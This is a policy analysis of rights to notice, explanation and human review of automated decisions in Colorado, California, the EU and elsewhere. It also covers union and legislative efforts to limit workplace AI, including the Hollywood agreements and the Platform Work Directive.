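### Notice with a deadline

Colorado has made one of the most detailed attempts to fill in the third column. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. If software materially influences such a decision and the person loses out, the company has 30 days to send her a disclosure. The legislature left the details to the state attorney general, whose office published draft rules on 11 August 2026, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under that draft,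 the disclosure must:

1. state the decision, for example that a bank closed the person's account;
2. describe what the software did and what any human reviewer did;
3. give the principal reasons;
4. disclose any score or inference behind the decision, and the personal data that produced it;
5. explain how to obtain and correct the data and how to ask for human review.

The draft also gives examples of how specific a reason must be. "Internal standards or policies" is too vague, but credit score and length of employment are acceptable. A company that can't explain how the software influenced the decision would be in breach. *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* (Fisher Phillips, 2026) concludes that employers could no longer use a tool whose vendor can't supply the reasons for an individual result.

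Colorado's thirty-day deadline for explaining a decision is soon enough for someone whose bank account was closed, but a job applicant may not learn that software was used until after the employer has filled the post. Colorado also requires notice before a company uses the software, but a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires employers to notify candidates in advance but not to give reasons afterwards.

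### What an explanation must disclose

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court there found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this ruling couldn't tell what the firm should hand over, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

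*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, reports that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

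An invented lender shows why that suggestion matters. Its software starts every applicant at 100 points, deducts 0.6 points for each percentage point of income that goes on debt, and deducts 5 points for each missed payment. Applicants need 60 points. Someone who spends 50 per cent of her income on debt and has three missed payments scores

100 − (0.6 × 50) − (5 × 3) = 55

and the lender refuses her. Debt cost her 30 points and missed payments cost her 15, so a notice that lists principal reasons would put debt first. An explanation of the kind the Court suggested would add that she would have passed with two missed payments, or with debt at 41 per cent. If she knows that one of the missed payments is the bank's mistake, the second explanation tells her that correcting it would get her the loan. Colorado's draft would give her the score and the data, but it doesn't require the lender to say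 what would have changed the outcome.

Europe and Colorado also treat trade secrets differently. In the EU, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Member states may not adopt a blanket rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure. In Colorado, the company can withhold the secret and only has to tell the person that it has done so.

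Business groups think even this asks too much. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce about a revised draft of 6 October. He objected to disclosing final scores, because people could use them to work out a model's logic and commit fraud. He also objected to naming every source of personal data, including those a data broker used. Tracing a broker's sources looks hard for a small company. The objection to scores is weaker, since an applicant who can't see her score or the data behind it can hardly show that either is wrong.

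### A reviewer, a deadline and a log

Someone who just clicks "confirm" can easily satisfy a promise of human review, so Colorado's act defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to change or override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, have training for the task, and understand the software's limits and main factors. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

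The August draft adds that, where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. Software may not assist in the review. The company must acknowledge a request within 10 days and answer it within 45, with reasons that respond to the person's own evidence. These deadlines match those in California's privacy law, according to a comment letter from lenders, the American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026). Where possible, the company must also suspend the decision during the review.

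For each review, the company must record who reviewed the decision, when, what evidence was available, and whether the reviewer upheld, modified or overrode it. An inspector can use these records to calculate how many people got an answer within 45 days and how many got the decision changed.

The main cost is staff time. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 adverse decisions a month, 5 per cent of the people affected ask for a review, and each review takes 30 minutes:

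10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 hours = 250 hours a month

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month before subtracting holidays and training, so the lender needs between one and two full-time reviewers. If it hires only one, that reviewer can complete 320 of the 500 monthly reviews, and the backlog grows by 180 a month. New requests wait behind the backlog, and during the third month the wait passes 45 days. The lender could see this in its log before any customer complained to the state.

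A reviewer who has to read evidence and write individual reasons may need more than 30 minutes. At 90 minutes, the same requests would take 750 hours, or nearly five posts. Such workloads are one reason Colorado's legislature required review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft lists factors for judging what is reasonable, such as the harm, the company's size and the cost of the review, and puts the burden of proof on the company. It presumes that a review is reasonable when the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing.

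A low reversal rate may mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers are approving its decisions without checking them. Timestamps help, because a reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each file can't have read much evidence. A stronger check would be to add files with known mistakes to the queue. If reviewers catch only 12 of 40 planted mistakes, they probably miss most of the real ones too. The August draft doesn't require this check. Companies must keep the log but don't have to publish figures from it.

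A right to review also can't replace testing the software, because reviews correct mistakes only for the people who ask. Suppose the lender's reviewers reverse 100 of the 500 decisions they review. If just 2 per cent of the other 9,500 were also wrong, 190 people would have wrong decisions that nobody reviewed.

### When the software counts as deciding

These rights apply only if the software played a large enough part in the decision, and legislators have set different thresholds for this. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may make such decisions only under certain exceptions, for example when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, companies must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

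A literal reading of "solely" would have let credit agencies avoid the safeguards in Article 22, because an agency could say that it only supplied a score and the bank could say that an employee made the decision. The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in its 2023 judgment on the German agency SCHUFA. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, keep or end a contract. The agency must then provide the safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 in another respect, by allowing automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could have made them.

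California's rules on decision-making software have a higher threshold than Colorado's, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals. In California, the software must "substantially replace" human decision-making. A company falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules apply if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

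When an employer gives equal weight to a software score and an interview, New York City's hiring law probably doesn't apply, and neither do California's rules if the interviewer meets the three conditions. Colorado's draft uses a nearly identical case as a model of what a disclosure should describe. Under the GDPR, much would depend on how heavily the employer relied on the score in practice.

California's approach has some merit because a company can avoid the paperwork by having a competent person make the decision. But the company judges whether its own reviewer is competent. Colorado's October draft tries to prevent this by presuming that the software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agrees with it. The company can show otherwise, for example with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objects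 that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software. That fairly describes the initial presumption, but the company can rebut it with its own records, which the rejected applicant doesn't have.

Colorado's act also has large gaps in scope. It covers public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so it may not apply to software that flags housing benefit claims. Most health providers and insurers follow separate rules. EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* criticises the number of exempt industries and the lack of a right to sue.

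### Which rights are law

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | In force | What the affected person gets | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Since May 2018 | Explanation on request, and human review of permitted automated decisions | Data protection authorities, and individuals in court |
| Illinois, employment | Since 1 January 2026 | Notice | State human rights bodies, and individuals after filing a charge |
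| California, larger businesses | From 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, explanation on request, and an opt-out or a human appeal | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado | From 1 January 2027 | Notice, reasons, correction, and human review where commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |

In Illinois, an employer that uses AI in covered employment decisions without telling employees commits a civil rights violation (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The legislature left the timing, content and delivery of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights, which drafted detailed rules but had postponed them as of 16 June 2026. An employer that mentions AI in one line of a staff handbook may therefore have complied, and a worker who wants to complain has no required wording to compare the notice with.

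Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, does specify what the notice must contain. An employer will have to state the tool's trade name and purpose and the categories and sources of data it uses. Earlier versions also required information about a right to opt out and a statement of the main reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators dropped both.

California's rules cover businesses above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Before processing people's data, the business must tell them how the software works and what will happen if they opt out. It can offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out. It doesn't have to offer either one for a hiring or admissions tool that only assesses ability to perform, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The tools that worry job applicants most may therefore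 be exempt from the opt-out and appeal requirement, and the employer makes the first judgment about whether its tool qualifies.

### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

Colorado's original 2024 act went further, requiring companies that used high-risk AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination as well as to inform people. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later and passed it on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both acts, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

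Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay the narrower act that replaced it. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new act to start on 1 January.

Colorado kept the rights to notice, correction and review but dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. The US government did nearly the reverse in its 2025 memorandum, which kept agencies' internal testing but removed notice of adverse decisions and most of the opt-out. Each seems to have dropped the requirements that the companies or agencies bound by them found most burdensome. Companies can predict the cost of a disclosure, but a duty to prevent discrimination exposes them to open-ended liability. Agencies already test software for their own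 purposes, but notifying people of adverse decisions invites appeals.

Enforcement in Colorado will be limited at first. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation can't be corrected or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period ends in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year and assumed it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time position. The lender in the staffing example would need about four times that much staff just to answer its own customers.

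The department held a hearing on 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January, when they take effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Companies asked for more time to comply at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding.

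### Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"

Florida's Senate borrowed the Blueprint's title for a bill with different contents. FSU College of Law's *AI Governance* lists measures including parental consent before minors use companion chatbots, a duty to tell users when they are dealing with AI, limits on AI-generated likenesses, and limits on government contracts with certain vendors. The list does not include a right to an explanation of a decision or to human review.

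The bill passed the Senate by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March 2026 and died in the House nine days later (Florida Senate, 2026). Governor Ron DeSantis supported it, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, wanted the federal government to deal with AI (Central Florida Public Media, *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’*, 2026). The Senate passed it again by 37 to 1 in a special session in April (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026), but it failed in the House the next day.

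### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Legislators who require human review assume that a person will notice when the software is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that relied on this assumption and found that research mostly contradicted it. People struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and to override it at the right moments. Green argued that such policies also did harm, because a nominal human check made faulty software look legitimate. He wanted agencies to provide evidence that their oversight would work and to get public approval before adopting an algorithm.

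Later experiments give a more mixed picture. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than identical advice from a human expert. But in the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert.

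*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI outperformed people. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so on many tasks a reviewer who sees only what the software saw is now more likely to make things worse.

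A reviewer on appeal can have information that the software lacked. In one of Colorado's examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software counted rental violations, although investigators had cleared her of some of them. The tenant has a record of this that the software did not. A reviewer who reads her evidence has the kind of advantage that made combinations of people and AI succeed in the experiments. Few of those experiments studied appeals, though, so this is more an argument for well-designed review than a demonstration that it works.

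The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the AI's score also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These interfaces reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but participants liked them less. A rule for appeals could similarly require the reviewer to record a provisional decision from the evidence before seeing the score.

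Colorado's draft requires less than that in some cases. In another of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, then confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence. That review would catch a malfunction, but it couldn't show that the cut-off was too high or that the credit score was wrong.

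## Workers' charters, labour law and union contracts

Colorado's human reviewer steps in only after a company has made its decision, and only if the person affected asks. Unions want a say earlier, and they can get one without a legislature by negotiating a collective agreement. This is a contract between an employer and a union that covers a whole group of workers, and the employer is bound by every clause. UNI Global Union wrote its ten principles of 2017 partly for use in such agreements. Nine years later, unions have turned some of their demands into contract terms and others into laws, but seldom in the form they asked for.

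### The four main demands

Most union charters include the same four demands, starting with consultation before an employer adopts AI. UNI asked for this in general terms. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation that most British unions belong to, made a more specific proposal in a model bill of April 2024, which would have required employers to assess the risks of AI and consult workers before using it for high-risk decisions about them. In its 2025 charter, the AFL-CIO also asked for workers to have a voice in the research and development of AI.

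Unions also want limits on monitoring. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) wants to bar employers from using biometric data, facial or emotion recognition, or any "human behaviour manipulation tool". The TUC's bill would have banned emotion recognition when it is detrimental to a worker.

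The demand for human decisions on dismissal has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, software may contribute but a person must decide. CUPE's 2025 bargaining guide recommends the strong form, which keeps AI out of discipline and dismissal altogether.

The last demand, a share of the gains, is the hardest to turn into a rule, because someone has to work out how much money the software saved. UNI gave it its own heading. In negotiations, unions usually turn it into something easier to count, such as pay, training or job security. CUPE's guide, for example, recommends clauses against contracting out to stop employers from handing union members' work to AI.

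### How a contract makes a clause enforceable

Suppose a warehouse's collective agreement contains this invented clause: "The employer shall not dismiss an employee solely on the basis of an automated score." The warehouse then dismisses a worker whose score for picking speed has fallen. In a typical American or Canadian contract, the dispute would go through these steps:

1. The worker or her shop steward files a written complaint, called a grievance, within a deadline set by the contract.
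2. Managers and union officials meet to try to settle it, often at two or three levels.
3. If they fail, the union can take the grievance to arbitration. The decision normally belongs to the union, not the worker.
4. An arbitrator whom both sides have accepted hears witnesses and reads the documents.
5. If the employer broke the contract, the arbitrator can order it to reinstate her with back pay. A court will enforce the order and will rarely reopen the merits.

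The contract names the duty-holder, and the grievance procedure provides a way to check compliance and a consequence for a breach. The arbitrator only has to decide whether the clause covers this dismissal, so nobody has to define "solely" or "automated score" for every workplace in the country. The arbitrator also doesn't need a technical standard for measuring picking speed, because the clause forbids dismissing someone on the score alone, even if the score is accurate.

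The evidence is mostly ordinary paperwork. The union would ask for the score, the manager's notes, the dismissal letter and records of when the manager opened the file and signed the letter. If the manager signed a minute after opening the file and left no notes, the manager probably relied on the score. In most dismissal cases the employer has to prove that it had a good reason, so missing records hurt its case. In most other grievances the union has to prove the breach. A clause limiting what monitoring software may collect is therefore harder to enforce than one on dismissal, because the union must first find out what the software does.

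### The Hollywood agreements of 2023

The best-known AI clauses came out of two 2023 strikes that were partly over AI, one by the Writers Guild of America (148 days) and one by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (118 days). The table lists some of the terms the unions won and what a grievance over each would need.

| Term | What the union has to show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| AI output "shall not be considered literary material", so a studio can't treat software as a writer | The studio cut a writer's pay or credit because of AI text | Drafts, contracts and credits |
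| A studio can't require a writer to use AI | Someone gave the instruction | Emails and the writer's contract |
| A studio must tell a writer if material it hands over contains AI output | The material contains AI output and nobody disclosed it | The studio's files and software accounts |
| A studio needs an actor's consent to use a digital replica, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" | The use went beyond the description | The signed consent and the finished film |
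| An actor whose replica appears in scenes of the same film generally gets paid for the days those scenes would have taken | The studio's estimate was too low | Shooting schedules |

The term on disclosure is the weakest of these, because a writer who receives an outline may be unable to tell that software wrote it. The term on pay is clever because it gives actors a share of the gains without anyone having to measure what the software saved. It relies instead on a unit the industry already uses. Suppose an actor earns $1,200 a day and the scenes with her replica run to 20 pages of script. If the crew normally shoots five pages a day, she would have worked four days and is owed $4,800. If the studio pays her for only two days, it has to explain its estimate to people who know how long a scene takes to shoot.

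The unions got less on two other points. The writers did not win a ban on using scripts to train AI, and their guild only reserved the right to argue that such use was already unlawful. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of an actor has to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over payment, but doesn't need the union's consent.

Contract terms also expire. The writers' agreement ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June 2026, so both unions had to bargain again less than three years after the strikes. CUPE's guide advises locals that no single "AI clause" can protect workers and that they should build up protections over several rounds of bargaining.

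### Two results in Ontario

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU), which represents over 200,000 public sector workers, now raises AI in almost every negotiation. One of its demands went before an arbitration board that was setting the terms of a new agreement with hospitals. This process is called interest arbitration, and it differs from grievance arbitration, in which arbitrators only interpret an existing contract. Ontario uses interest arbitration for hospitals because their staff may not strike.

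The board's award of 17 August 2026 covers 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. OPSEU had asked that hospitals notify it whenever they expected to use AI. The board, chaired by Colin Johnston, refused. According to Canadian HR Reporter, it found that the agreement's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

Despite the refusal, OPSEU can now quote the board's reading if a hospital brings in AI without following the existing article. But the union had asked for a duty that begins when a hospital expects to use AI, which may be long before anything changes on the wards. Interest arbitrators in Ontario generally try to reproduce the deal the two sides would have reached if a strike had been possible. This makes them reluctant to award something new, and few employers have yet agreed to AI clauses that a board could copy.

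More than 6,100 University of Toronto staff were ready to strike on the day students returned in autumn 2026, but after three months of talks they reached a last-minute deal. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, describes the deal's "letter of intent" on AI, one of the first in Canada. Feyisama Adara of the union's bargaining team called it "the first point on the board". The letter recognises a need to protect employees' data, have humans review employment decisions, offer AI training, and monitor how AI affects administrative work.

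The letter touches on three of the four demands, if training counts as a share of the gains, but it would be difficult to enforce. An arbitrator can decide whether an employer gave 30 days' notice much more easily than whether it failed to recognise a need. Canadian arbitrators also don't treat every letter attached to an agreement as part of it, so the union may first have to argue that it can file a grievance.

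Wexler reports that Canadian employers have been reluctant to go further because they say the technology is moving too fast and nobody yet knows its effects. That is a reasonable argument against detailed rules about particular products, but a weaker one against a duty to notify the union, which would work the same way whatever the software did.

### California's second attempt

Unions that can't win a clause in bargaining can ask legislators for it, and a law also covers workplaces without a union. California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that it would also have barred employers from using these systems to punish unionising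 or infer a worker's religion. The state labour commissioner and public prosecutors would have enforced it with civil penalties, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, as quoted by National Law Review, he objected most sharply to its "unfocused notification requirements", which would have applied to a business using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill failed to deal directly with misuse. His objection to the notices has some merit, because workers will soon stop reading them if employers have to send one for every scheduling program and spreadsheet formula.

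Senator Jerry McNerney returned in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) describes the version he introduced, which was about disciplining and dismissing current employees and left job applicants out. The version that the legislature passed works as follows, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers:

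1. An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone on the basis of software output alone.
2. If it relies primarily on the output, a person has to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses.
3. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

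The employer must also give the employee written notice explaining how it used the software, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026). The association was part of a coalition that opposed the bill.

The weak point is the choice of evidence in step 2. Suppose a tracking system records a delivery van as parked for two hours because it lost its satellite signal, and the software recommends dismissing the driver for idling. A manager who rechecks the tracking data will see a parked van and confirm the recommendation, while one who calls two customers on the route will discover the mistake. Either check seems to satisfy the law as enacted. The word "primarily" also means that the employer is the first to decide whether it needs corroboration, much as New York City's employers decide whether they need a bias audit.

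The driver may be able to challenge the data directly by pointing out the gap in the satellite record. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, workers can request a copy of their own data from the last 12 months that the software primarily used for the decision, and employers may not use customer ratings as the only or main input.

Unions had pushed for nine AI bills in 2026 and won seven, as Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored several of them, lists these among the new laws:

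- SB 951 requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer or predict workers' emotional states, or to collect their neural data.
- AB 1979 keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals.
- AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people.
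- AB 1609 requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

The 15-minute rule is the easiest to test, since anyone with a phone and a clock can check it without seeing any software. The ban on inferring emotions comes closest to the wording of a union charter, but a worker would have to know what the software infers before complaining. None of the laws on this list requires an employer to consult workers before it introduces AI.

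The bill may have succeeded the second time because it was narrower, but the politics had also changed. Union leaders had told Newsom that the AI bills would affect their support for the presidential run many expect him to make. He still vetoed two bills meant to protect health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said that unions still had work to do on AI in health care and on human oversight.

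### New Jersey's proposed FAIR Act

New Jersey's unions have put almost their whole programme into one bill, the Fair AI Regulations Act (S-4075/A-4981). According to FAIR Act NJ (2026), the campaign site of the state's AFL-CIO, the bill would bar employers from using AI systems on workers' devices to monitor them off the clock. People would remain responsible for hiring and firing. Employers would have to tell workers what productivity quotas they are held to, and could not set dangerous ones. The bill would also require transparency audits and let workers and unions challenge automated systems.

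Public employees would get more under the bill, including retraining, displacement benefits and a say when AI threatens their jobs. California's laws mostly leave out this kind of consultation and sharing of gains, and the bill offers them only to public employees. States have reason to start there because federal labour law largely keeps them out of private-sector bargaining. At the end of September 2026, the unions were still campaigning for the bill to pass.

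### The Platform Work Directive

Europe's most detailed law on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, covers people who find work through apps. European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets these duties for companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms:

- **Banned data.** A platform may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while she isn't working or offering to work. It may not use them to predict whether she will join a union or to infer her health, ethnicity or migration status.
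- **Notice.** By the first working day, the platform must explain in writing which automated systems affect her, the main factors they consider and how much each factor counts. It must do so again before changes that affect working conditions.
- **Evaluation.** At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of automated decisions, with the involvement of workers' representatives. The staff who do this must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for using it.
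- **Human decisions.** A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- **Reasons and review.** The worker must get written reasons by the date such a decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.
- **Consultation.** The platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated systems or change them substantially. They may bring an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one, within reason.

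These duties meet much of what unions asked for, and several are as easy to check as a contract term. An inspector can compare the date of a suspension with the date of the written reasons. But two of the deadlines can conflict. A platform whose decision infringes a worker's rights must correct it within two weeks of making it. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. It has until 24 March to answer her, but it had to correct the mistake by 15 March.

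The directive also lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, and lets unions bring cases on workers' behalf. Data protection authorities enforce most of the rules on algorithmic management and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If facts suggest that a platform dismissed someone for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

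Platforms often treat their workers as self-employed. Under the directive, courts must presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of the rules on data, notice and human decisions also protect the self-employed. But the right to consultation belongs to employees' representatives, so a courier's legal status determines whether her union can use it.

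A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas suggests why review matters. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). By those figures, roughly one worker in seven had lost access to work through a mistake. The figures are self-reported and come from Texas, but the platforms use similar methods in Europe.

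### Which countries met the deadline

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law, in this case by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of a report by the news site EUobserver. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published a timetable. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

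Simet and Bacciarelli, writing in Tech Policy Press the day before the deadline, counted three countries that had implemented the directive, not including Lithuania, and eight that had not even published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had urged the government to produce one in time (Bronowicka and Kocher 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Unions also warned that some countries planned to weaken labour law while implementing the directive (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The directive forbids governments to use it to justify lowering protection.

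The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that, on the day of the gig-work directive's deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a whistle-blower directive. But a courier in Berlin can't use the gig-work directive against a private platform until Germany passes a law to implement it, because EU directives don't bind private companies directly.

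The GDPR has already produced results for platform workers. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions of drivers. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of such cases was merely symbolic, according to *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), an OnLabor article by a Swedish union lawyer. The GDPR also protects people outside the platform economy, such as warehouse and call-centre staff, who get none of the specific rights in the Platform Work Directive.

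The table sets the four demands beside the binding terms and laws that come closest to them.

| Demand | Union contracts | California laws of 2026 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before adoption | Hollywood studios bargain over synthetic performers; Ontario arbitrators refused a notice clause | Information about layoffs caused by AI | Duty to inform and consult, with an expert at large platforms |
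| Limits on monitoring | Toronto letter recognises a need to protect data | Bans on inferring emotions, collecting neural data and AI surveillance in bathrooms | Bans on several kinds of data |
| Human decision on dismissal | Toronto letter recognises a need for human judgement | Corroboration if the employer relies primarily on software | A person must decide and give written reasons |
| Share of the gains | Actors paid for the days a replica replaces | None | None directly, though employee status can bring a minimum wage and paid leave |

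Legislators have been most willing to ban uses of AI that few employers would defend in public and to require a human signature on dismissals. Neither measure burdens most employers much. Consultation can delay a project and sharing the gains costs money, which probably explains why workers have won consultation rights and a share of the gains mainly where they could stop work or where EU law already required employers to consult.

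### What unions can't reach

About one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and in the private sector about one in seventeen does. Without a union, there is usually no union contract to enforce and no representative to consult. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform workers directly if they have no representatives, but informing workers individually isn't the same as bargaining with them.

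Employers with unionised workers can invoke management rights. Many union contracts leave the employer every decision they don't restrict, typically including the choice of equipment and software. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they often argue that buying software is a business decision and that they only have to discuss the software's effects. The OPSEU ruling shows that an old clause on new technology can count as a reason not to write a new one on AI. In the EU, according to OnLabor, the employer's prerogative to use AI in its decisions is ultimately at stake.

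Workers also rarely have access to the software. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that she has struggled with a tool that scores her empathy because she has a hoarse voice. If her contract banned discipline based on unfair scores, her union would have to show that hoarseness lowers the score. It could have several people read the same script and compare their scores, but that requires running the vendor's software. An American employer must give a union the information it needs to handle a grievance, but the employer may have only the scores, and the vendor hasn't signed the union contract.

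A union can avoid the problem by bargaining for a clause that doesn't depend on how the software works. Enforcing "No employee shall be disciplined on the basis of an empathy score" requires no test of the software, only the disciplinary letter and whatever the manager relied on. CUPE's strong form of the demand on dismissal follows the same reasoning. But such a clause also rules out software that might treat workers more fairly than their supervisors do.

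### Bargaining for a whole sector

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would extend the reach of contracts. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on that knowledge. It supports the PRO Act, a long-stalled federal bill that would make it easier to form a union and penalise employers who obstruct one.

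The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough. Under sectoral bargaining, which several European countries use, one agreement sets terms for all the employers in an industry, including those without a union. A call-centre company that agrees not to use AI to score its staff's voices may lose contracts to competitors that haven't agreed, but a sectoral agreement binds them all. Vendors selling to the industry would also have to build software that fits the agreement, which no single employer could demand.

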